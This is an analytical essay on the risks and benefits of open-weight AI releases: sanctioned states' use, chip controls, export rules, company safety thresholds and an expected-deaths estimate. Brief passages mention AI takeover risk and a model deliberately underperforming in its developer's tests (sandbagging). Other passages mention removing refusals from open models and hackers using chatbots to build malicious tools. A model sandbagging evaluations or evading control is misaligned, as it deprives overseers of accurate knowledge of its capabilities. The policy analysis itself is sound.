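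Iran presented a prototype of a national AI platform in March 2025. Officials told Biometric Update that it used open-source technology and domestic computing, didn't use foreign APIs, and would keep working if the country lost its internet connection. Sharif University of Technology, one of the institutions involved, is under sanctions. Because these are officials' descriptions of a prototype, they are better evidence of what Iran wanted from open technology than of what it got. Still, a rented model can't offer independence from both sanctions and the internet.

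### Military use with few chips

According to Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*, before DeepSeek-R1 appeared in 2025, one side of the American debate about open weights focused on Chinese misuse of American models and the other on innovation, transparency and democracy. In the best-known case of misuse, Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, although Meta's licence prohibited military use. Their tool, ChatBIT, was meant to process intelligence and answer military questions. They trained it on only about 100,000 records of military dialogue, and the research didn't establish that any unit had put it into service.

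If Meta had withheld Llama, the ChatBIT researchers might have had to use a weaker model for some months. Withholding an American model today would barely affect them, because the best open models are Chinese. By 2025, the Chinese military was requesting DeepSeek in its tenders.

Iran is short of chips and suppliers, so it is a better test of what open weights do for a weaker military. Leeron Walter of the data protection company Teramind told Fortune (2026) that Iran would be safer running Llama or DeepSeek on its own machines than misusing a monitored American service. That reasoning is sound, but Iranian hackers have often used American services anyway. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) describes several cases. One group used Google's Gemini to write and debug malicious tools. Another, probably tied to Iran's intelligence ministry,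 reportedly used ChatGPT to refine a script for deleting an American company's databases.

B includes closed models for a few hackers with false accounts, at least until the developer bans the accounts, but not for a ministry with thousands of staff, which can't run on false accounts. A sanctioned state can therefore gain less from an open release in hacking than in ordinary administration.

Recorded Future, a security company, concludes that AI sped up what Iran was already doing and created no new military capabilities. A lack of skill seems to have been one limit. Researchers who examined a campaign against Iranian activists found that AI had helped the attackers build it quickly but couldn't make up for their poor technical understanding. Nobody has independently confirmed that Iran used AI on the battlefield. Iran's progress with drones and surveillance appears to depend more on Russian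 and Chinese partners than on anything it could download.

The clearest benefit was in propaganda. A group whose customers include the Iranian government uses AI to make two-minute animated videos in about a day. A small studio needs few chips to do this. But the cases in the report rarely identify an open model, and most of the detailed evidence comes from companies monitoring their own closed services.

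### How many chips it takes to serve a model

A state only has to download the weights once, but it needs computing power for every word the model produces. Kimi K3 runs on one server with eight GPUs, but Moonshot recommends at least 64 GPUs for a service with many users. Estimating how many people a given number of GPUs could serve requires some assumptions.

K3 uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, and each parameter takes about two arithmetic operations, so one token takes roughly 208 billion. An H100 can theoretically do about a thousand trillion operations a second, enough for 4,800 tokens. Real services produce far fewer, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Suppose that each GPU produces 500 tokens a second, and that 15% of a day's use falls in the busiest hour (both invented figures). The number of GPUs needed is then

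GPUs = users × tokens per user per day × 0.15 ÷ (3,600 × 500)

| Service (invented figures) | Daily users | Tokens per user per day | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry, questions and drafting | 10,000 | 20,000 | 17 |
| Ministry, agents | 10,000 | 200,000 | 167 |
| Public, questions and drafting | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 417 |
| Public, agents | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 16,667 |

The ministry needs only 17 GPUs for questions and drafting, fewer than Moonshot's recommended minimum of 64. It could buy all 64 and have spare capacity, or accept slower service on three eight-GPU servers. Renting 64 H100s would cost about $92,000 a month at $2 per GPU-hour.

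Serving a million people who each ask a few questions a day would take several hundred GPUs. Agents need far more because they may write thousands of words of reasoning and code per task. The estimate leaves out spare machines for breakdowns and the computing needed to read users' documents, so the true numbers could easily be twice as high.

A state can reduce the number of GPUs it needs by accepting a weaker model. One that uses a tenth as many parameters per token would need roughly a tenth of the GPUs. According to the Atlantic Council, laptops going on sale in late 2026 can run models with about 120 billion parameters on their own. Officials with such laptops wouldn't need a server for routine drafting.

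### What chip controls still restrain

Once weights are public, chip controls mostly limit how much a state can use a model, and have much less effect on which model it can use. Eight servers can hold the recommended 64 GPUs, and it would be very hard to stop a determined government from obtaining that many. Chip controls therefore do little to restrain an intelligence unit with a few hundred analysts, a hacking team or a propaganda studio.

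*Apertus* estimates that 4,096 GPUs could train the Swiss model in about 90 days. Serving agents to a million people would take four times as many GPUs, permanently. Chip controls can still make that very difficult for a sanctioned state. They can also restrain surveillance that uses a large model to read most of a population's messages, hacking operations that run thousands of agents at once, and any attempt to train a frontier model. But they also limit some of the best uses of an open release, such as an AI tutor for every pupil.

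Chip controls on China also affect other states, because Chinese companies develop the leading open models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that American chip controls have so far helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead. If that is right, the controls also lower R for every government that relies on Chinese weights. Graylin and Rosenwasser disagree, arguing that the gap narrowed during three years of restrictions, which may have pushed China to build cheaper open models. But the gap might have narrowed faster if China had had more chips, so the narrowing doesn't show that the controls failed.

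*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes China's support for open weights as partly a way to offset its shortage of computing power. Chip controls may therefore slow Chinese developers while giving them another reason to release their model weights.

### The dispute over restricting releases

In January 2025 the United States issued a rule to control the export of the largest models' weights. The rule exempted published weights, and the government rescinded it in May. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work on open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. The estimates above suggest that chips are one such chokepoint for uses that need thousands of GPUs. Another is the point before the weights are published, but for most of the leading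 open models, China decides whether to restrict publication.

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer depends on whom the ban covers. If the United States banned Chinese models at home, Iran could still download them. Sharma (2026) doubts in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that a ban on downloads would be lawful, and notes that every restriction Congress has passed applies to the government's own purchasing. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of mid-October, the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over claims that they had copied American models.

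A ban on publishing American weights would affect allies more than enemies. About three-fifths of the foreign models that national projects build on are American, and the projects using them would have to switch to another supplier. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that domestic rules penalising open models would give other countries the lead in them. This is a good argument against the United States acting alone, but a much weaker one against an agreement with China that no developer should publish a particularly dangerous model.

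CNAS recommends making access to American AI more predictable, because no country, even among America's closest allies, will accept full dependence on it. More reliable access would reduce what an ally worried about losing access gains from open weights. It would not change what sanctioned states gain, because the United States restricts their access on purpose.

China could do more than the United States to limit what those states can download. It proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October, but Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) says the controls exempt AI technology already in the public domain through open-source releases. AsiaOne adds that open-source exports would get simplified licensing and that the controls wouldn't apply to access through APIs and apps. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi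 K3.1 Pro in early November, while the consultation on the controls was still open.

The exemption covers what is already public, so it gives other countries little assurance about the next model. Cheung and Wang expect a tiered system in which basic models stay free, frontier models face a security review, and the most sensitive ones are limited to domestic use. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, a 2026 column in The Straits Times, argues that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the supply, though it is not doing so.

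If China did shut it off, a sanctioned state could keep using every model it had downloaded. It might also be able to rent newer Chinese models through an API, which would make its B high again. But the Chinese company providing the API could read its requests and close its account.

### Depending on the next release

Sharma argues that countries which adopt Chinese weights still become dependent, because they need the next release and everything around the model, and compares this to how Huawei's cheap network equipment led countries to rely on Chinese suppliers. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that consisted of DeepSeek running on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. The Centre for Future Generations similarly warns that using Chinese open models uncritically replaces one dependency with another. Chatham House accepts that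 middle powers may still be dependent if they use foreign open models, but considers this significantly better for them than relying on closed ones.

Chatham House seems right, mainly because the two kinds of dependence cause trouble at different speeds. Foreign customers lost Fable 5 overnight. If Alibaba stopped publishing Qwen, models built on it would keep working as well as before and fall behind only over the following months, giving their owners time to find another base. The computing for SEA-LION's Llama version cost perhaps $150,000 to $200,000, so a government could afford to repeat the work on a different model.

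Sharma agrees that the dependence is shallow for now and that a ministry able to retrain on an American model next quarter is only "a shopper". The worry is that engineers, software and chips will gradually build up around one family of models. Last spring, eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model running on their hardware the day it came out, although moving a Chinese model to American chips still takes only days.

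The supply of good open-weight base models is also uncertain. Chavez noted early in 2026 that Meta had decided not to release the weights of Muse Spark in its current form and that Alibaba was signalling a more closed approach. In October CNAS published *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* Meta has since released its smaller Glimmer models and Amazon has released Ergo, so a government that wants an American base model still has some choice.

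Some governments prefer to avoid the problem by training their own models. About 40% of national model projects now start from scratch, the highest share so far, and CNAS attributes this to fear of losing foreign suppliers. All of these models are far behind the frontier, but they can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents, and the fine-tuned model does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. In the January data, 43 of the 50 national model projects had published their weights or planned to, so a state that can't afford to train a model could start from one of those.

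## How to weigh the classes against one another

A developer can't publish a model's weights for hospitals and withhold them from criminal gangs. A single decision affects every class, and affects them differently, so anyone who judges a release has to combine those effects.

For harm, the most direct way is to add the classes up. In each class, multiply the number of hostile actors by the uplift each one gets and by the harm that follows from each unit of uplift. The total is

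H = Σ (N × U × w)

where N is the number of hostile actors in a class and U is the uplift of one of them, in the capability-months worked out earlier. The weight w is the harm to expect from one capability-month in such an actor's hands. It depends on how much damage the actor's attempts do, how often it makes them and how many of them defenders stop.

### The invented example, continued

The earlier example gave a state agency 28 capability-months, a skilled group 72 and a novice 27. Like those figures, the numbers of hostile actors and the weights below are invented. One unit of harm is the harm a skilled group does with one capability-month.

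| Class (invented figures) | Hostile actors | Capability-months each | Weight | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State agencies | 5 | 28 | 10 | 1,400 |
| Skilled groups | 200 | 72 | 1 | 14,400 |
| Novices | 20,000 | 27 | 0.01 | 5,400 |
| Total | | | | 21,200 |

The frontier laboratory and the firm add nothing to the total, because the release gave them no new capability. An agency does a thousand times as much harm with a capability-month as a novice does, but the agencies still contribute the least of the remaining classes, because there are only five of them and they already had a model nearly as good. The skilled groups account for about two-thirds of the total.

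Any values for N and w would be guesses. Nobody has counted the novices who would commit a crime if a model made it easier, and the harm they would do is even harder to estimate. The sum is therefore most useful for finding out which guesses most affect the result.

| Change to the example (invented figures) | Agencies | Groups | Novices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,400 | 14,400 | 5,400 | 21,200 |
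| An equal open model follows after one month | 350 | 2,400 | 900 | 3,650 |
| No equal open model for two years | 1,400 | 57,600 | 21,600 | 80,600 |
| Somebody builds a simple app for the new model only | 1,400 | 14,400 | 19,800 | 35,600 |
| Novices succeed at something new | 1,400 | 14,400 | 54,000 | 69,800 |

In the two-year case, the agencies' gain still ends after four months, when their own next model is ready. The app is the one that raised a novice's uplift to 99 capability-months in the earlier example. In the last row, novices' weight rises from 0.01 to 0.1 because they can do something they couldn't do before, such as taking over a computer instead of writing scam emails.

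Timing changes the total by a factor of 22, but the groups remain the largest contributor throughout. Raising the novices' weight makes novices the largest contributor instead, increasing their share from a quarter to more than three-quarters. They would already contribute as much as the groups at a weight of 0.027, and nobody can estimate such a weight that precisely.

A developer's best course also depends on which class dominates. Skilled groups can strip out a model's refusals, so a developer worried about those groups would do better to remove dangerous material from the training data or delay the release. Refusals may hold back novices, at least until a skilled group republishes the model with the refusals removed.

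The weights aren't fixed, either. If maintainers use the same release to repair their software, w falls for everyone who attacks it. If a skilled group turns its method into a tool for novices, the extra harm appears in the novices' row even though the group made it possible.

### Rules that don't add

Many people who worry about open weights use a rule other than adding up the effects across classes. Some judge a release by the worst thing anyone could do with it, or by the least skilled actor it makes dangerous. Others ask whether it spreads power or leaves it concentrated. The table applies these rules to the same invented release, assuming that a catastrophe takes 55 points of capability and a serious local crime takes 15.

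| Rule | What the release changes (invented figures) | Class that decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of harm | Adds 21,200 units, 14,400 of them from groups | Skilled groups |
| Worst outcome | Takes agencies from 50 points to 57, past the 55 for a catastrophe | State agencies |
| Least skilled dangerous actor | Takes novices from 13.5 points to 18, past the 15 for a serious crime | Novices |
| Spread of power | Takes a group from 48% of the frontier laboratory's capability to 64% | Everyone behind the frontier |

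The release looks harmful under the first three rules, each time because of a different class, and looks good under the rule about power.

Judging by the worst outcome makes sense if that outcome is so bad that no ordinary benefit could make up for it, or if its probability is too uncertain to use in an expected-value calculation. But the verdict would be the same whether there were one hostile agency or five, and even if the agencies were a week away from finishing an equally good model of their own.

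The case for watching the least skilled actors is that skill is scarce, so when a crime requires less skill, many more people can commit it. Researchers can also test for this effect with volunteers, as they did in the biology trials. But most people who become able to do something terrible don't want to do it, which weakens the case.

A rule about the spread of power counts everyone's gains, including criminals'. Its result also depends on what the frontier laboratory does next. If the laboratory's new model scored 95 points, the group would be back at 51% of the laboratory's capability.

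### Why benefits need their own sum

An analyst needs to calculate the benefits separately rather than reverse the sign of the harm sum. In most classes, well-meaning actors far outnumber hostile ones, they carry different weights in the sum, and much of what they gain isn't capability. In the example, the firm gained no points but saved $30,000 a month.

Suppose 1,000 firms (an invented number) each saved that much for six months, and the older open model couldn't have done their work. Together they would save $180 million. Comparing that with 21,200 units of harm requires a price per unit, and nobody has agreed on one. An activist's privacy and a small state's independence have no obvious price. The firms that save money are also mostly not the people who get robbed, and the savings are fairly predictable, while most of the harm might come from one rare disaster.

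An analyst can still work out a break-even price for a unit of harm. Dividing the $180 million in savings by the 21,200 units of harm gives about $8,500, so if savings were the only benefit, the release would be worthwhile as long as a unit of harm cost less than that. With the higher weight for novices, the break-even price falls to about $2,600.

The savings per unit of harm hardly change if an equal open model would have followed after one month. The harm falls to 3,650 units and the savings fall to $30 million, or about $8,200 per unit. A developer who argues that a release does little harm because a rival was about to publish an equal model should also accept that its benefits are small for the same reason.

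Companies have committed to this weighing without explaining how to do it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends security levels to stop people from stealing the weights of dangerous models, but allows an exception if the company decides the benefits of an open release outweigh the risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to explain in regular reports whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. Tse and colleagues expect different actors to reach different conclusions about the same model, partly because they tolerate different amounts of risk.

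### The actors that companies name

Companies' thresholds show which actors they have in mind when they decide whether a model is dangerous. Zhang collected the descriptions in twelve policies as they stood in April 2026. Amazon refers to "a non-subject matter expert" for biological and similar weapons, and for hacking it refers to someone with an undergraduate's understanding. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker in either area, although Nvidia publishes open models.

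The four policies below go into more detail. Two of them, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, have not come up yet. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach.

| Company | Actors named for biological and chemical weapons | What the company compares the model with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds; well-resourced teams | For novel weapons, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
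| OpenAI | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background; experts | For novices, the tools available in 2021 |
| Google | Low to medium resourced actors | A world without generative AI |
| Meta | Small cells with low or moderate skill; well-resourced, highly skilled groups | Existing tools without general-purpose AI |

Anthropic illustrates its threshold for well-resourced teams with the example of a programme that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model crosses the threshold if such a team could use it to complete work that would otherwise require recruiting one of the world's few hundred best specialists.

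The lower thresholds follow the rule about the least skilled dangerous actor, and the higher ones are closer to the rule about the worst outcome. Meta openly adopts the worst-outcome rule. It starts from a list of catastrophes, works back to how people could cause them, and then tests whether a model would "substantially contribute" to any of them. None of the four companies states how many hostile actors it assumes. Google's threshold is closest to the sum, because it refers to additional expected harm, which depends on how many people try.

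For hacking, the companies say much less about who the attacker is. OpenAI asks whether a model removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working at scale, and Meta asks whether it can find flaws that would take a team of experts a month or more. Anthropic has no separate threshold for hacking. The companies are probably more concerned about speed and volume, since plenty of people already know how to hack.

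These thresholds cover only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If 20,000 novices each stole $5,000 (invented figures), their victims would lose $100 million, which is far below that level. OpenAI handles smaller harms through other safety work, but a model could cause many of them without crossing any threshold.

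The baselines in the table also leave out recent open models, so they can overstate what a new release adds, as can trials that compare a model only with the web. A fixed baseline keeps a series of small steps from going unnoticed, but it doesn't measure what a developer's own release would change.

### When a rival has already released

Several companies bring the next-best alternative back in through a separate provision, which lets them relax if a rival has released something equally dangerous.

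OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system that crosses one of OpenAI's thresholds without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI announced the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause.

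OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival means little if the rival's model is open. Anyone can remove that model's refusals and nobody monitors private copies, so almost any safeguard would be more protective. How much protection remains then depends on OpenAI's own judgement of the overall risk.

Google treats other companies' models as one of several factors in deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if similar models are public and have few protections.

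According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment with a weaker one, arguing mainly that if it slowed down alone, less careful developers would take the lead.

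Anthropic can now rely on a comparison with rivals. If the comparison plays a major role in a decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve. Anthropic must also publish what it knows about competitors' models and what it has done to encourage regulation.

The same policy covers the opposite situation, in which Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risks. This matches the example's arithmetic, in which a release does the most harm when nobody else would have supplied the same capability for a long time.

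These provisions mostly concern closed models, but they also affect what an open release adds. An open release gives closed developers a reason to weaken their safeguards. If they do, hostile users can get more out of closed models, and the next open release appears to add less because those users already have a better alternative. Each decision may be reasonable on its own, but the harm that anyone can do keeps increasing.

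Because developers share no standard, one company can decide that a model is too dangerous to publish while another publishes an equivalent with minimal testing. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes this problem and proposes a common set of tiers in which a developer earns the right to release more openly by demonstrating safety.

### A threshold written for open models

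Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote their threshold rule specifically for open weights (Tse et al.). The rule has four factors: the environment in which people will run the model, the people and failures that could cause harm, the capability that a well-resourced actor could extract, and society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, or resilience. A release crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed society's resilience.

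This resembles the harm sum without the numbers. The threats correspond roughly to N, while environment and resilience both affect w. Tse and colleagues want a single overall judgement rather than a separate test for each part, so two careful people could easily disagree about the same model. Their one firm conclusion is that a capability should count as dangerous at a lower level in an open model than in a closed one. The developer of an open model can't choose its users or withdraw the model, so it needs a larger margin of safety.

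Developers then sort models into three zones. They can publish green models in full, but they stage or restrict the release of yellow models and suspend the release of red ones. The framework's example of a staged release is GLM-5.3, where staging gave selected security partners a two-week head start but placed no lasting limit on anyone.

A model that exceeds the best closed models should get the most intensive evaluation, including an outside audit, while one well below them needs only light measures. But closed models are an odd baseline for hostile actors whom closed developers turn away. The invented release scores 60 against a frontier of 75, so it might qualify for lighter treatment, yet nearly all of its 21,200 units of harm come from groups and novices who had only the older open model. GLM-5.3 was also behind the frontier at release, but it was more than twice as good at developing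 attack code as its open predecessor.

It's also unclear whose resilience should count. Tse and colleagues note that the same capability can be above the threshold in one society and below it in another, but an open release reaches every society at once. A developer could judge by the least prepared country, which would rule out many releases, or by its own country, which would leave other countries to bear the risk.

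Z.ai has an obvious interest in a rule that leaves the decision to developers, but it has put more in writing than most open developers and has accepted in principle that it should suspend some releases.

### An estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried to quantify both the harm and the benefit of releasing open models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use biological weapons. Greenblatt estimated that releasing such models would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, compared with a world where only closed models were that capable and their safeguards worked well.

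In most years the actual number of deaths would be zero. Nearly all the expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic. COVID-19 killed about 30 million people, and Greenblatt thinks the models would raise the yearly chance of something similar by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths. Reaching 100,000 through pandemics of that size alone would take an increase of about a third of a point, so the estimate must also include other attacks, a few of them worse.

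The figure depends heavily on how many would-be attackers are at least slightly competent, which nobody knows. Greenblatt also thinks one well-publicised attack might inspire others, as has happened with mass shootings. Better defences would lower the figure, particularly if companies that make DNA to order screened their customers' requests more carefully.

Greenblatt then values each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the cost of the deaths between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary benefits of having such a model open instead of closed are that large. Nagle and Yue's estimate supports this doubt, putting existing users' gains from open models in 2025 at $1.23 billion at most. That figure is incomplete and use has grown since, but it would have to be about eighty times larger to reach the bottom of Greenblatt's range.

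Greenblatt nevertheless concludes that releasing these models would probably do more good than harm, because it might reduce the much larger risk that AI systems eventually escape human control and take over. Greenblatt puts the chance of such a takeover at roughly 30%, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity, mostly in that way. Open weights might help because they let safety researchers outside the big companies study and modify capable models, and because they make the public and governments more aware of what AI can do.

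The result depends almost entirely on the size of that risk. Twenty per cent of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion, so a year of open release would offset 100,000 deaths if it reduced the larger toll by one part in 16,000. No study could detect an effect that small, and no one could rule out an equally small increase, which might occur because open models also help more people build powerful AI. Greenblatt acknowledges this possibility and calls the benefits uncertain.

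Greenblatt's practical advice is more cautious than the conclusion. Greenblatt would not campaign for such releases, because of the deaths they would cause, but thinks people who mainly fear an AI takeover shouldn't campaign against them. Greenblatt also says developers should at least remove virology from the training data and support DNA screening, and would expect open releases to do net harm once models could speed up AI research by about half, or could copy themselves and survive without human help.

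One of several objections is that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models of the time, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and mostly worked with models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. If so, developers could publish only small models and keep most of the research benefit, while postponing the danger until small models also became capable enough. They could also remove biology from a small model's training data without losing many customers. Greenblatt replied that researchers do use models of 70 billion parameters and will probably move to larger ones as their tools improve, but he agreed that the question is open.

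Another objection is that terrorists rarely try to kill as many people as possible. Simple, deadly methods already exist, and hardly anyone uses them. Greenblatt accepts that this lowers the risk a good deal, but points out that a probability of a fraction of a per cent requires only a few competent attempts. Someone else thought 0.1 points was too low. Another worry is that a dangerous model might deliberately do badly in its developer's tests, and the developer might then release it without knowing what it could do.

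The laboratory trial in which novices did no better with models than without them doesn't refute the estimate, which applies only to models that do help. The trial is evidence that the models of mid-2025 weren't yet good enough to help, and the best open models have improved since.

The figure of 100,000 expected deaths a year also measures the effect of such models being available at all, not the effect of one developer's decision to release one. If an equally capable open model would have followed a month later, a single release would account for about a twelfth of that figure, or roughly 8,300 deaths. The full 100,000 is the relevant number for a government considering a rule for all developers.

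### Power in a few hands

Another argument for open weights is that the harm sum leaves out actors who gain no uplift from a release. A frontier laboratory already has a better model, so it adds nothing to the sum, however much damage it could do. If the greatest danger is what a few companies or governments might do with AI that nobody else has, adding up the uplift of hostile users does not count that danger.

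A capable model can do the work of many skilled people, so whoever controls the best models controls something like a very large workforce. When those models are closed, a few companies decide who can use them and on what terms. A government can also give those companies orders, as the United States did when it told Anthropic to cut off foreign users. When the weights are open, everyone else has a model that nobody can withdraw.

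Tse and colleagues describe three ways open-weight release spreads power. New firms can compete without paying for frontier training, people in poorer regions can adapt models they couldn't have built, and more people gain a say in how developers test and govern AI.

Closed developers take the danger seriously too. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that could automate research fast enough to disrupt the global balance of power. At that point, it recommends that every frontier developer limit what its employees, including the chief executive, can do with its models. But Anthropic doesn't promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't. Outsiders would also have to trust the company to enforce such limits on the people who run it.

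Open weights may be a weaker remedy than they appear. The best open model was about three months behind the best public closed ones in early December, and laboratories have stronger unreleased models. A three-month lead is modest today but could become decisive if AI greatly accelerated AI research. Weights are also of little use to people without chips. Serving agents to a million users would take more than 16,000 GPUs by the earlier estimate, and companies and states that are already powerful own most of the world's chips.

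Spreading open models can concentrate power in other ways. Four Chinese companies under one government supply most of the best ones. Police forces can run them privately as easily as dissidents can. If individuals became able to start a pandemic, governments would probably respond with far more surveillance, which would give them more power.

Meta applies the same safety standards to open, closed and partly restricted releases, so a model that crosses a threshold needs adequate protection in every case. This is sensible for preventing misuse, but the standards cover what a model might enable and leave out the possible harm to people who would go without one if it were kept closed.

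How much weight the argument about power deserves depends on whether the worst abuses would come from a few actors with a great deal of capability or from many with a moderate amount. Greenblatt points out that closed developers could reduce the need for open weights in safety research by giving outside researchers better access. That access wouldn't resolve the concern about power, because the company could revoke it.
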